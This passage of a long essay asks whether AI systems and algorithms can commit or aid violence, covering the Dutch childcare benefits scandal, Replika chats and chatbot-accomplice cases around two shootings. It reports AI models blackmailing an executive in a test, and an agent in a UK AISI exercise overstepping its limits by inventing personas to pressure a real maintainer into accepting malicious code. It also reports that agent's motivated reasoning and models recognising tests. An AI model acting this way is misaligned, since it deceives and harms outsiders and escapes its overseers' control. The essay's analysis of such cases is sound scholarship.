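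Another objection is that the models were only playing a part. A model trained on millions of stories may recognise a thriller and continue it in the expected way, and an actor who stabs someone on stage has not been violent. Lynch and colleagues tested this by telling Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real before acting. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. If it had only been acting out a story, one would expect the opposite. This is not decisive, since its conclusion that the situation was real might itself have been part of the story. The comparison with an actor also cannot excuse every harm. An actor whose knife turned out to be real would have killed someone, and so would a model connected to a real alarm, even if it was only playing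 a part.

### Robots run by language models

AI comes closer to physical violence when it controls a robot. Companies have begun to use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to turn spoken requests into a robot's actions. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, tested whether such models would refuse harmful requests. They wrote 31 tasks, ranging from taking away people's mobility aids to theft, blackmail and sexual predation.

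Azeem and colleagues told each model that it controlled a robot that could speak to people and handle objects with its arms. They asked the model to fill in a table rating how feasible each task was and, in one version of the test, whether it was acceptable. The models did not move any robots. The instructions described the tasks as objects to move and facts to pass on, without naming the kind of abuse involved.

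Azeem and colleagues treated a model as unsafe for use in robots if it failed even once. A model failed if it rated any harmful task as acceptable, or any harmful or impossible task as feasible. Every model failed, and Lindahl (2025), writing for Carnegie Mellon University when the study appeared in a journal, reported that each approved at least one command that could cause serious harm.

That is a sensible standard for deciding whether to put a robot in someone's home, but it is too strict for a failure to show that a system is disposed to violence. A model that rates stealing a wheelchair as feasible but unacceptable fails the test, although its answer is correct. Approving a task in a table is not the same as carrying it out. A model that did approve a harmful task may have missed the harm because the wording was bland. A robot that takes away a woman's crutches because it was told to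 tidy up has made a terrible mistake, but it was not trying to harm her.

The people who set the task matter more here than in the Anthropic study, where the models came up with blackmail themselves. In Azeem and colleagues' test, the request already contained the harmful idea, and one of their main worries was that abusive partners and other people would deliberately use a robot to cause harm. If a man orders a robot to take his wife's crutches and it obeys, explaining what happened doesn't require calling the robot violent. The functional argument is stronger if the man says only "make sure she stays at home" and the robot takes her crutches without being told to.

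### The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 incident

In July 2026, an AI agent acted against a real person during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. The test was a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

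In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The volunteer who maintained the project had to approve the code, so Mythos 5 invented several people and used them to press him to accept it. He refused, and UK AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

The attack was clearly not violence on the narrow definition, since it involved no force and no injury. It probably falls outside WHO's definition too, because a few pushy messages from strangers are unlikely to cause even psychological harm. Finlay counts unsuccessful attempts, so on his view the attack's failure would not rule it out, but its aim would count against it. Mythos 5 was trying to obtain a piece of protected data, which looks more like burglary than assault. The case would be different if the code had been meant to wreck the computers of people who installed it.

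A person who did all this would be called a hacker or a fraudster, and it is hard to see why the standard for violence should be lower for a machine. Pressure and deception without injury are therefore not enough to count as violence. The incident is still important for the functional argument because it met every condition except injury. Outside any simulation, an agent picked a target, worked out how to manipulate him and kept going, and no person had decided on any of those steps.

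UK AISI, which set the task, contributed to what happened. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also points out. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve by permitted means. UK AISI accepts that its design partly enabled the behaviour, but notes that the agent sometimes acted the same way when it had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly. UK AISI seems to have been careless, but it would be strange to say that the testers attacked the maintainer. Anyone who thinks that all wrongdoing must belong to a person will therefore struggle to name a person who did what Mythos 5 did.

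### Whether the model took its target for a real person

During the incident, Mythos 5 referred to the people it targeted as "personas" and treated them as part of the exercise. If it thought the maintainer was a character in a game, the comparison with an actor is a good one. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this for UK AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took the model's summary of its earlier work, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue in a simulation.

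With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in every observed run. When the researchers stopped and asked it directly, it usually replied that attacking would harm a real person. They then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, and it went ahead in only 3 of 25 runs. The prohibition therefore had far more effect than the information that a real person would suffer.

Järviniemi and colleagues also found that the model often gave bad reasons when arguing that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, it took signs that he used AI coding tools as evidence that he was an AI, although many human programmers use them. All the errors that the researchers classed as clearly invalid supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. They call this a form of motivated reasoning and think the most likely motive was to finish the task, though they admit that their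 evidence for the cause is indirect.

From Dennett's intentional stance, this looks more like recklessness than malice. Nothing suggests that Mythos 5 wanted the maintainer to suffer, since it would presumably have left him alone if there had been an easier way to get the data. Its behavior is closer to that of Kavanaugh's speeding driver, whose recklessness the US Supreme Court did not consider enough for a violent felony. The replays are also limited by having taken place in a simulation, so a model that called its surroundings simulated was correct.

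### Results on newer models

Mythos 5 was an unusually bad case but not the only one. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the incident from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models. Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated scenarios of the same general kind and tested eight models on them. They recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason it gave in its written reasoning.

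| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
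| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The models' reasons matter as much as the rates. GPT-5.5 never attempted a delivery, but mainly because it expected to fail, which is not to its credit. Opus 5 more often wrote that it would not attack an outsider. The view that only people can be violent relied partly on the idea that a machine cannot reject a goal because of what pursuing it would do to someone. Some of these models at least produce that reason and then act in accordance with it. However, in replays of the incident, models also said that an attack would cause harm and carried it out anyway, so what a model writes about harm does not reliably show why it acts as it does.

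The low rates for Anthropic's newest models are encouraging, but the models may have become either less willing to attack outsiders or better at recognising a test. Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs that someone might be testing its alignment, meaning whether it would behave as its developers intended. The later Anthropic models did so much more often, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. GPT-6 Astra's 32% may overstate what it would do to a real person, because it wrote in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated.

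## The view that automated decisions can be a form of violence

Some critics of programs that rank benefit claims by risk call the result violence. They point out that losing the money for food, rent or medicine can injure a person as badly as a beating. The guard robot and Mythos 5 each targeted a particular person, a burglar in one case and a programmer in the other. A ranking program also picks people out, but not in order to do anything to them, and the officials who act on the ranking may never meet anyone on it. These critics don't think it matters that nobody involved was angry, or even paying attention.

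### Onuoha's "algorithmic violence" and Hoffmann's "data violence"

Mimi Onuoha (2017) proposed the term "algorithmic violence" in *On Algorithmic Violence*, an essay on GitHub, as a first attempt to name "newer, often digital and data-driven forms of inequity". She used it for the violence an automated system inflicts by keeping people from meeting their basic needs. She added that this violence grows out of exploitative social, political and economic systems, which also make it worse.

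Her examples, several of which Strahovnik quotes, vary widely in seriousness. A shopper looks at a T-shirt online and then sees advertisements for it on every site for the rest of the day. Uber and Lyft drivers follow their apps' instructions to make trips that seem sensible or to chase special offers, and end up earning less. Facebook tells people to use their real names and then deactivates the accounts of those whose names don't look real. Employers' software rejects job applications because the CVs lack the right keywords.

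The T-shirt example does not meet Onuoha's definition, because an annoying advertisement doesn't keep anyone from eating. The drivers' case comes closer if they live on the pay they lose. Whether the job applications qualify depends on how many employers use the same software. One rejection rarely deprives anyone of a livelihood, but if every large employer in a town buys the same software, a man whose CV it can't read may never get an interview, even though no employer decided to exclude him. Defenders of the term would have a stronger case if they kept the definition and dropped the T-shirt example.

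Anna Lauren Hoffmann, an information scholar at the University of Washington, introduced a similar term in *Data Violence and How Bad Engineering Choices Can Damage Society* (2018). Her examples include Google software that labelled a photograph of Black friends as gorillas, and airport scanners that flagged transgender travellers' bodies as threats. She granted that "violence" might seem a dramatic word for engineering accidents, but used it because they result from people's choices and those choices can be harmful or even fatal.

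This reason is not enough by itself. A restaurant owner who buys cheap fish also makes a choice that can have fatal outcomes, and most people would call that negligence. A later article, *Terms of inclusion* (Hoffmann, 2020), gives examples in which the violence is beyond doubt. US officials used special censuses of the Choctaw, Creek and Eastern Cherokee to prepare for their forced removal, and used census data to intern Japanese Americans during the Second World War. These cases show that data can be an instrument of violence. They give less support to calling a mislabelled photograph violent, because nobody used the label to do anything further to the people in the photograph.

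### The older ideas behind the terms

Onuoha's term builds on Galtung's idea of structural violence. In an interview with Alexandra Gilliams, *Dismantling The House Tech Built*, Onuoha said that digital systems operate on top of much older forms of structural violence and make it "neater, more categorized". She added that people often don't know which group a system has put them in, so they can't find the others and organise. This seems to differ from older kinds of discrimination. A woman whom an employer turned away in 1950 because of her sex usually knew why and knew who else was in the same position, whereas a man with a high risk score may never knowingly meet anyone else who shares it.

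Other writers start from bureaucracy. Hoffmann took her term from the legal scholar Dean Spade's "administrative violence", meaning the harm that state offices make possible when they sort people by race, gender, ability or national origin. She extended the idea to private companies, partly because state and private data are hard to separate. States, for example, regularly consult data that internet companies hold. Strahovnik also traces the argument to Hannah Arendt, who described bureaucracy as rule by nobody, a tyranny without a tyrant, because it leaves people with no one to argue with. Arendt thought such people would be more tempted to use violence themselves, but she did not call bureaucracy itself violent.

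Researchers have since applied the idea to particular workplaces and cities. *Algorithmic violence*, by Huws and three anonymous co-authors (2024), applies it to bullying in universities, where managers use metrics and automated monitoring to pressure staff. Sara Safransky's *Geographies of Algorithmic Violence* studies a commercial algorithm that rates local property markets. City officials across the United States use it to guide development. Safransky calls the violence "repetitive and standardized" and argues that it helps concentrate poverty in particular places.

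Epistemic violence is the kind furthest from physical violence. Philosophers use the term for silencing people or refusing to take in what they know, for instance by disbelieving a witness because of her race. Strahovnik discusses a 2023 article by Blessing Mbalaka, who applied the term to two image generators, DALL-E 2 and Starry AI, because they drew Black families inaccurately and made up patterns for traditional clothing. An inaccurate picture of a family may be insulting, but it doesn't meet Onuoha's definition, because nobody goes hungry as a result. Disbelief can do far more damage when it comes from someone who controls a person's income.

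### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents can claim an allowance towards childcare costs from a department of the tax authority. When the Netherlands created the system in 2005, the government rejected advice to let officials make exceptions in cases of hardship. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), a report by a committee of the Dutch House of Representatives, examines this decision and its consequences. The government argued, in effect, that the department had so many payments to make that it should "operate like a machine". The law was bad, but no parent had lost anything at this point, so it would be premature to speak of violence.

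After a Bulgarian gang's benefit fraud became a scandal in 2013, the department began to check more claims before paying them. A risk-classification model trained on correct and incorrect applications selected suspicious ones for officials to check by hand. It used several dozen indicators, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021), the model scored applications by their risk of inaccuracy rather than fraud.

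The Dutch data protection authority found that the model's use of nationality was discriminatory from at least March 2016 to October 2018. The tax authority also still held records of more than 1.4 million people's dual nationality in May 2018, although it should have removed them in 2014, as NL Times reported in *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). The regulator later fined the tax authority €2.75 million, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*. "Discrimination" is the right word here because it specifies who got worse treatment and on what ground, and the regulator could act on it. "Violence" would be less specific, and it does not fit because an extra check is not an injury.

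The injuries came from what officials did to parents they suspected. When investigators had doubts about a childcare provider, the department often stopped the allowances of all the parents who used it, sometimes without warning and before looking at any of them individually. Senior officials assumed that 80% of such parents were in the wrong, but the committee found no figures to support this. In the CAF 11 case, the department treated parents this way even though investigators had found no evidence of fraud at the provider. "Discrimination" describes this treatment less well, because parents of every nationality at a suspected provider could lose their money together. Their complaint was instead that nobody had looked at their individual cases.

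The department then applied an "all or nothing" rule. If a parent had missed a signature or not paid their full share of the costs, the department reclaimed the whole year's allowance, even though the parent had already spent it on childcare. For example, a mother who received €9,600 in a year and failed to pay €500 of her own share would owe €9,600, while a proportionate rule might have cost her €500. The allowance was highest for parents with the lowest incomes, so the poorest parents generally faced the largest debts.

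The law did not explicitly require this. In 2009 the government's lawyer advised that officials could reclaim a smaller amount and should judge each case on its merits, though he thought a case could be made for the strict rule. The department chose the strict rule, and the country's highest administrative court accepted it until October 2019. Critics who follow Galtung see the lawyer's advice as important evidence that the harm was avoidable and that officials knew of an alternative.

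The repayment terms depended on whether officials attributed the debt to "malice or gross negligence". If they did, the parent had to repay everything in 24 equal instalments, which for the mother in the example comes to €400 a month. If she missed payments, the authority could seize her car or force the sale of her home. Other parents could ask for a repayment plan based on what they could afford, and usually had to pay for only two years.

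Between 2012 and 2019, officials applied the label to roughly 25,000 to 35,000 people. A later check of a random sample suggested that 94% of these decisions were unjustified by the standards of 2020. Some of the parents in that 94% may still have done something wrong, because the figure includes cases in which officials had not properly recorded their reasons or had not told the parents what they were. Even in those cases, the department ruined people without being able to show why.

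An internal memo from February 2016 proposed giving the label by default, without any check, to any parent who owed more than €3,000, so that staff could quickly clear 7,000 requests for repayment plans. This rule is an algorithm, though a clerk could apply it by hand. Under it, the mother's €9,600 debt would have counted as proof of malice, although the debt was that large only because the department had reclaimed the whole year's payments. The committee could not establish what came of the proposal.

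Many families spent years in poverty. The authorities took hundreds of children from their parents as a result, NL Times reported in *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024). Jurgen and Gerda Deceuninck, the first witnesses at a later parliamentary inquiry, were still fighting to get their children back from foster care when the inquiry published its report, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024). The Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), as the report is titled, held all three branches of government responsible and concluded that they had destroyed people's lives.

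### What "violence" adds in the Dutch case

If the department had deleted nationality from its model and picked parents for checks at random, the discrimination would have stopped, but a parent who had forgotten a signature would still have lost a year's allowance and perhaps her home. The word "discrimination" therefore describes only part of what went wrong, and critics have some reason to want a stronger one.

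But "injustice", the word the first committee chose for its title, still applies in the lottery case. "Violence" mostly adds severity. Onuoha's definition applies only when people cannot meet their basic needs, which excludes a wrong parking fine that is unjust but leaves no one hungry. A writer could convey the same thing by calling the harm a grave injustice and describing what it did to people. That phrase is duller, but it makes readers less likely to look for an attacker who may not exist.

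Parts of the debt recovery fit even the WHO's definition of violence fairly well. Officials deliberately used the state's power to take people's property, deprivation was a likely result, and the definition does not require that anyone wanted that result. (Read this way, it may also cover much ordinary debt collection, which some people will think is a reason to read it differently.) But officials, not an algorithm, seized the property. The model helped choose which applications got a closer look. People decided on the "all or nothing" rule, the stopping of whole groups' allowances and the malice label, and other people carried out those decisions.

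A defender of the term can reply that the officials behaved like software, applying a rule to a file without considering anything outside it. Case workers' reports also show that they thought parents were unlikely to be acting in good faith, which is close to what philosophers mean by epistemic violence. This describes the department fairly, but it supports the idea of bureaucratic violence better than that of algorithmic violence.

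### Irion and Saugmann on whether to keep the word

Defenders of the term disagree about how broadly to apply it. *Toward a Critique of Algorithmic Violence* (Bellanova, Irion and colleagues, 2021) is a discussion among six scholars of law, international relations and technology, published with their disagreements left in. They want to study how algorithmic systems contribute to particular kinds of violence, including in border control and war, and how these systems change what people accept as legitimate.

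Kristina Irion, a law scholar, was the most doubtful. She observed that her colleagues were using "violence" for physical harm, discrimination and effects that nobody could clearly identify, and that the violence often came from the people and processes around the algorithm rather than the algorithm itself. She asked whether they should reserve the word for algorithms that "mean and do harm" and find other names for unfairness and exploitation. She also warned that if nearly every use of data is violent, criticism becomes meaningless, because there is no non-violent alternative to recommend. Courts generally need a definite harm and someone whose action caused it to award damages, so she worried that a vague idea of algorithmic violence would be of little use to lawmakers.

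Rune Saugmann replied that a clearer definition would bring back the old, mostly pre-digital understanding of violence. In his account, Google turned YouTube into a "radicalization machine" after 2013 and helped extremism spread, even though it intended no harm. He argued that the term is valuable because it can expose practices that escape accountability when they are not violent in the traditional sense.

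Irion's test is too strict if she meant it literally. Few algorithms intend anything, except perhaps in the thin sense that Dennett's intentional stance allows, so almost none would count as violent. The test would also exclude the Dutch case, where nobody seems to have wanted families to lose their homes. Her warning about alternatives is much better. It counts against anyone who calls data collection in general violent but cannot describe a nonviolent version. It doesn't rule out every use of the term, because critics of the Dutch system can name an alternative, which is to reclaim only what the parent owes. The government adopted roughly that rule in December 2019.

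Saugmann is right that a harmful practice can escape blame because it breaks no recognised rule. The highest Dutch administrative court approved the "all or nothing" policy for years. He gives less reason to think that calling the policy "violence" would have exposed it. The court eventually changed its position, and the committee mainly criticised officials and judges for ignoring proportionality, the ordinary legal principle that a penalty should fit what someone did.

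### Strahovnik's critique

The Slovenian philosopher Vojko Strahovnik objects to the whole idea of algorithmic violence. He accepts that people who use the term have noticed real problems, but thinks it describes them badly. Like Irion, he complains that some writers treat every use of algorithms as violent. He thinks this makes the term ambiguous at best, leaves it unclear who suffers the harm, and ignores useful systems such as those that help doctors detect disease. He grants Saugmann's point about untraditional practices, but asks for one good example that existing words can't describe.

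This objection defeats the broadest versions of the view and the claim on the T-shirt, but not Onuoha's definition, which a system for detecting disease plainly doesn't meet. The request for an example is also a little unfair, because a word can be useful for grouping cases together even if each case can be described without it. For example, "murder" is still a useful word, although people can describe a murder as an unlawful killing with a certain state of mind.

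Strahovnik, a sceptic, tests the term against his opponents' own ideas of violence. He notes that most of their examples fail the WHO definition, but thinks relying on this would beg the question because they deliberately chose a different one. He argues that Galtung's structural violence requires a whole social structure, and an algorithm is at most part of one or one of its means. He adds that not every bureaucracy is violent. In the study of universities, he attributes the burnout and depression mainly to how managers run the institutions. He says the image generators' mistakes may come from biased training data, and he finds no example in which the algorithm's own operation produced the epistemic violence.

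The Dutch case supports his point about structure, since replacing the risk model would have left most of the system in place. Defenders of the phrase "algorithmic violence" could answer that it works like "gun violence", which names the means without excusing the person who fired. But they would then have to give up Onuoha's wording, in which the algorithm itself inflicts the violence.

Ricaurte Quijano (2025), in *Algorithmic assemblages of power*, avoids the problem by defining an AI system more broadly, as an "assemblage" that includes the companies, workers, laws and institutions around the software. The system is then no longer just a part of the structure. She begins with a song by Walter Ferguson, a Costa Rican calypso singer, about losing his pension. In the song, a computer lists him as having money and property, the officials all accept this, and they take the pension away. Ricaurte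 Quijano calls this an injustice that results from structural violence. In her account, harm is the effect of violence on particular people and places.

This answers Strahovnik's objection, but if "AI" includes the pension office and its officials, then saying that AI was violent to Ferguson adds little to saying that the pension office was. Ricaurte Quijano also defines violence as a capacity to produce harm that comes from inequalities of power. An institution can have that capacity without using it, so on this definition a powerful ministry would be violent before it had done anything to anyone. Irion's objection about missing alternatives applies fully here, since large institutions will always have more power than the people who deal with them.

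Strahovnik's most serious charge is that the term hides people. Algorithms have no intentions, he argues, and are tools that people make and use, so attributing violence to them can obscure who decided what. It also encourages technological determinism, the belief that technology shapes society regardless of what people do. Many critics of AI share the worry about blame. Ricaurte (2022), in *Ethics for the majority world*, counts the displacement of responsibility among the effects of automation, and Hoffmann's definition of data violence expressly includes the people and companies that supply the technology. The danger is real for Onuoha's wording, but Strahovnik's preferred words don't escape it. "The algorithm was biased" lets a minister off at least as easily as "the algorithm was violent". (Whether a machine can ever leave a true responsibility gap, where no person seems fairly to blame,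 is a separate matter.)

### Whether more exact words work better

Strahovnik prefers to speak of bias, discrimination, exclusion or a lack of transparency. His model is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which does not use the term "algorithmic violence". It bans certain kinds of manipulation and exploitation of vulnerable people, and it classifies AI systems for hiring and managing workers as high-risk because they can threaten people's rights and repeat past discrimination. An employer can learn much more about what to change from these rules than from being told not to be violent.

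For writing rules, he is clearly right. But exact words can also make a problem look smaller than it is. If a face-recognition system makes more mistakes with Black faces, calling the problem "bias" implies that the system needs more photographs of Black people. Hoffmann describes companies that hired low-paid workers to photograph homeless people and students, without being open about it, to make face-recognition datasets more diverse. This improved the data but hardly helped the people in the photographs. A rule about AI would also have missed much of the Dutch scandal, because reclaiming a whole year's allowance over a missing signature doesn't require AI.

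Critics can make this argument without the word "violence". In *Why Algorithms Remain Unjust*, Balch (2024) criticises "algorithmic reformism", the attempt to make algorithms fairer and more transparent while ignoring who has power over them. He wants the people who use these systems to have that power. His criticism is as structural as Onuoha's, but he describes the problem as injustice. Defenders of "algorithmic violence" therefore have a good case against replacing the term with "bias", but a much weaker one against replacing it with "injustice".

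Neither vocabulary has had much practical success in the Netherlands. The data protection authority called the tax office's methods discriminatory in 2020, and parliament's committee called the treatment of parents an unprecedented injustice. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. In 2024 the same regulator reported that "very little has changed" and that government agencies still widely used discriminatory algorithms (DutchNews, *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data*). In May 2026 NL Times reported that a commission was again urging a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

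## The view that a chatbot can be an accomplice to violence

When a gunman has asked a chatbot for advice, there is a clear attacker, unlike in the case of the Dutch parents, and the dispute is about whether the chatbot, or the company that runs it, shares responsibility for what he did. People who think a chatbot can be an accomplice extend the idea of accomplice liability, which covers those who help or encourage a criminal, to something that only produces text.

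People who hold this view don't have to claim that the chatbot is itself violent. Many people would say that a getaway driver is guilty of a violent robbery but would hesitate to call the driver violent.

### Four roles in harm

A chatbot can take part in harm in several ways, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, sort by two questions. One is whether the AI or the user started the harmful behaviour. The other is whether the AI took part directly, by doing it or helping with it, or only indirectly, by encouraging it or letting it pass. The answers give four roles:

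| | The AI takes part directly | The AI takes part indirectly |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI starts it** | Perpetrator: carries out the harmful behaviour itself | Instigator: encourages the user to do it, or makes it seem normal |
| **The user starts it** | Facilitator: joins in, or supplies tools, resources or other help | Enabler: encourages or endorses it, or fails to discourage it |

A chatbot that suggests hitting someone, when the user had no such idea, is an instigator. If the user already wants to hit someone, a chatbot that helps with the plan is a facilitator, and one that merely approves is an enabler. The chatbot was an enabler in one conversation that Zhang and colleagues studied, where a user asked whether it was all right to hit their brother with a belt and the chatbot replied that it was fine with that.

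The instigator, the facilitator and the enabler who encourages someone resemble people whom the law treats as accomplices. An enabler who only fails to object is more like a bystander, who usually isn't legally liable. The definitions also don't require anyone to have known what the user meant to do. By the same definition, a shop that sells a kitchen knife to a future murderer would be a facilitator, though nobody would prosecute it. This isn't a problem in a scheme for studying how conversations go wrong, but putting a chatbot in one of the roles does not settle whether it, or anyone else, is to blame.

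Zhang and colleagues suggest how blame might depend on the AI's role. They assign the most responsibility to an AI that acts as a perpetrator, but they want developers and companies held accountable for it. They attribute an instigator's part in the harm to the developers' design choices, and a facilitator's or enabler's to the company's failure to build adequate safeguards. People are accountable in all four cases, so someone who thinks only people can be violent could accept the whole scheme.

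### The Replika study

Zhang and colleagues developed the roles by studying Replika, a companion chatbot launched in 2017 that acts as a friend or romantic partner. They collected 35,390 excerpts from 10,149 users' posts on a Reddit forum between March 2017 and March 2023, many of them screenshots of conversations. Two researchers sorted 2,000 excerpts by hand, and OpenAI's GPT-4o model sorted the rest. Just over 10,300 excerpts contained harmful behaviour by the chatbot. Harassment and violence was the largest category, with 34.3% of the harmful instances.

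The 34.3 percent figure is a share of the harmful instances, and comes to about one in ten of all the excerpts. Nearly half of it is sexual misconduct, such as advances that continued after the user had said no. Antisocial behaviour, such as pretending to rob a bank, makes up 10 percentage points, and physical aggression only 8. Most of the physical aggression took place in role-play, where the chatbot described hitting or shooting someone in a shared story. Such stories can upset people, as examples from Zhang and colleagues show, but they are very different from helping someone commit an attack.

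Users also chose which conversations to post, and people are more likely to share one that shocked them than an ordinary one. Some had given the chatbot imaginary guns and knives on purpose to see what it would do. The automated sorting may also have raised the total, since the researchers found harm in about 23% of the excerpts they sorted by hand, compared with 29% of the whole collection.

The rates that Zhang and colleagues measured are almost no guide to current chatbots, because Replika before 2023 was a far weaker system. The roles they described are still more relevant, though they saw no case in which an AI carried out harm on a user's behalf, which an AI agent could now do.

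### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded several others at Florida State University (FSU). Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a 20-year-old student, with murder and attempted murder, and he has pleaded not guilty. WLRN's *Alleged FSU shooter consulted ChatGPT on when to attack* (2026) describes more than 13,000 messages between Ikner and ChatGPT, going back to March 2024. He wrote repeatedly about suicide and about Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. He also asked about weapons, how Florida treats school shooters and when the student union was busiest. Two hours before the attack, he asked how the country would react to a shooting at FSU, and ChatGPT described a lockdown, crowds of reporters and condolences from the president.

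In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," he said in his office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026). The announcement cites Florida's rule on accomplices, under which anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime that is then committed or attempted may be as responsible for it as the person who commits it. Uthmeier also said that ChatGPT had given the gunman "significant advice", including about weapons, according to CBS News' *Florida opens criminal investigation into OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged role*. He made these allegations after an initial review of the chat logs.

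OpenAI told CBS News that ChatGPT "is not responsible for this terrible crime". It said the chatbot had answered factual questions with information available in public sources and had not encouraged anything illegal. The company also said that after learning of the shooting, it identified an account it believed was Ikner's and gave the information to the police.

On Florida's account, ChatGPT was a facilitator, because Ikner raised the subject and ChatGPT supplied information. OpenAI disputes the blame but doesn't really dispute this role, since public information can still help someone and Zhang and colleagues' definition requires only that the AI helped. OpenAI also denies that ChatGPT was an enabler in the sense of encouraging Ikner. The evidence so far supports this denial, because the reported exchanges about the attack consist of questions and answers. But an AI can also be an enabler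 by merely failing to discourage someone, and a matter-of-fact description of the news coverage after a shooting hardly counts as discouragement.

A lawyer for the family of Robert Morales, one of the two people killed in the Florida State University (FSU) shooting, announced a suit alleging that ChatGPT may have facilitated the attack, WLRN reported. A woman who sued OpenAI alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged it. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss her case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A survivor sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August 2026, Sutton (2026) reported in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*.

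OpenAI has also asked the court to dismiss three suits over the shooting, arguing that a chatbot is not liable when someone uses facts to commit a crime, and that ChatGPT is not a product and so cannot be defective (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* summarises the motion). The second argument matters here because a product claim treats ChatGPT as a badly made thing, like a car with faulty brakes. Plaintiffs can win such a claim without showing that anyone meant to help a murderer, so a win would not mean the court had found that a chatbot can be an accomplice.

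As of early December 2026, there were no public reports of criminal charges against OpenAI or of a ruling on its motions. The criminal case against Ikner was also moving slowly in May, when he first appeared in court in person, according to WUWF's *The accused gunman in last year's FSU shooting made his first in-person* (2026). Prosecutors were seeking the death penalty, and the trial was set for October. His lawyer argued that the alleged chats and the investigation into OpenAI had complicated the case, but the judge said he disagreed.

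### What a human adviser would have known

Uthmeier begins his statement with "if", conceding that ChatGPT is not a person whom Florida can charge. This fits with Jonathan Hall's remark that the computer is not in the dock. Whether Uthmeier's statement is true depends on whether a person who had sent Ikner the same answers would be guilty of murder.

Whether a person in the chatbot's place would be an accomplice depends on which person one imagines. If a friend had exchanged 13,000 messages with Ikner, knew that he was suicidal and fascinated by McVeigh, and then told him when the student union was busiest, a jury might well conclude that the friend knew he was planning an attack. A librarian on a telephone enquiry desk, who takes hundreds of calls a day and keeps no notes, would have given some of the same answers to the same questions. The librarian would have committed no crime, because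 an accomplice has to intend to help with the crime or, in some places, at least know about it.

ChatGPT was like the friend in how much Ikner had told it, but it may have been more like the librarian in how little it connected one message with another. Engadget's *Families of Tumbler Ridge shooting victims sue OpenAI* (2026) quotes a blog post in which OpenAI made the related point that a single message may seem harmless even when a pattern across conversations suggests something worse. This helps explain why ChatGPT answered, but it also suggests that OpenAI could have built a system to look for such patterns.

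The defence that the information was public would be weak for a human who knew about the plan. If a man tells a shopkeeper that he is about to rob the bank next door and asks when it closes, the shopkeeper is helping with a robbery if he answers, even though the hours are on the bank's door. Accomplices are usually guilty even if the criminal could have managed without them. OpenAI's claim that it could not have known about the plan is therefore much more important than its claim that the answers were public.

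A criminal case against OpenAI would probably depend on what its employees knew and did. Florida has subpoenaed the company's policies and training materials on users who threaten to hurt others, its rules for reporting possible crimes to the police, and charts showing who was in charge. These documents could show that someone ignored a known danger. If nobody at the company saw Ikner's messages before the shooting, it is hard to see how anyone there could have intended to help him.

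### Tumbler Ridge and the failure to warn

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, allegedly killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then six people at the local secondary school, five of them children. Police found her dead, apparently by suicide. People at OpenAI had seen her chatbot messages months earlier, and the main accusation against the company is that it failed to warn the police.

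The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that an automated system flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and attack planning". According to the plaintiffs, an internal safety team recommended sending the chat logs to the police, but company leaders overruled it and deactivated the account instead, and she then opened another. They also allege that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, controlled the decision, and that OpenAI cared more about its reputation than about the danger. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision on whether to refer the account to the police. He also rejected the suggestion that the people who made these decisions don't put safety first.

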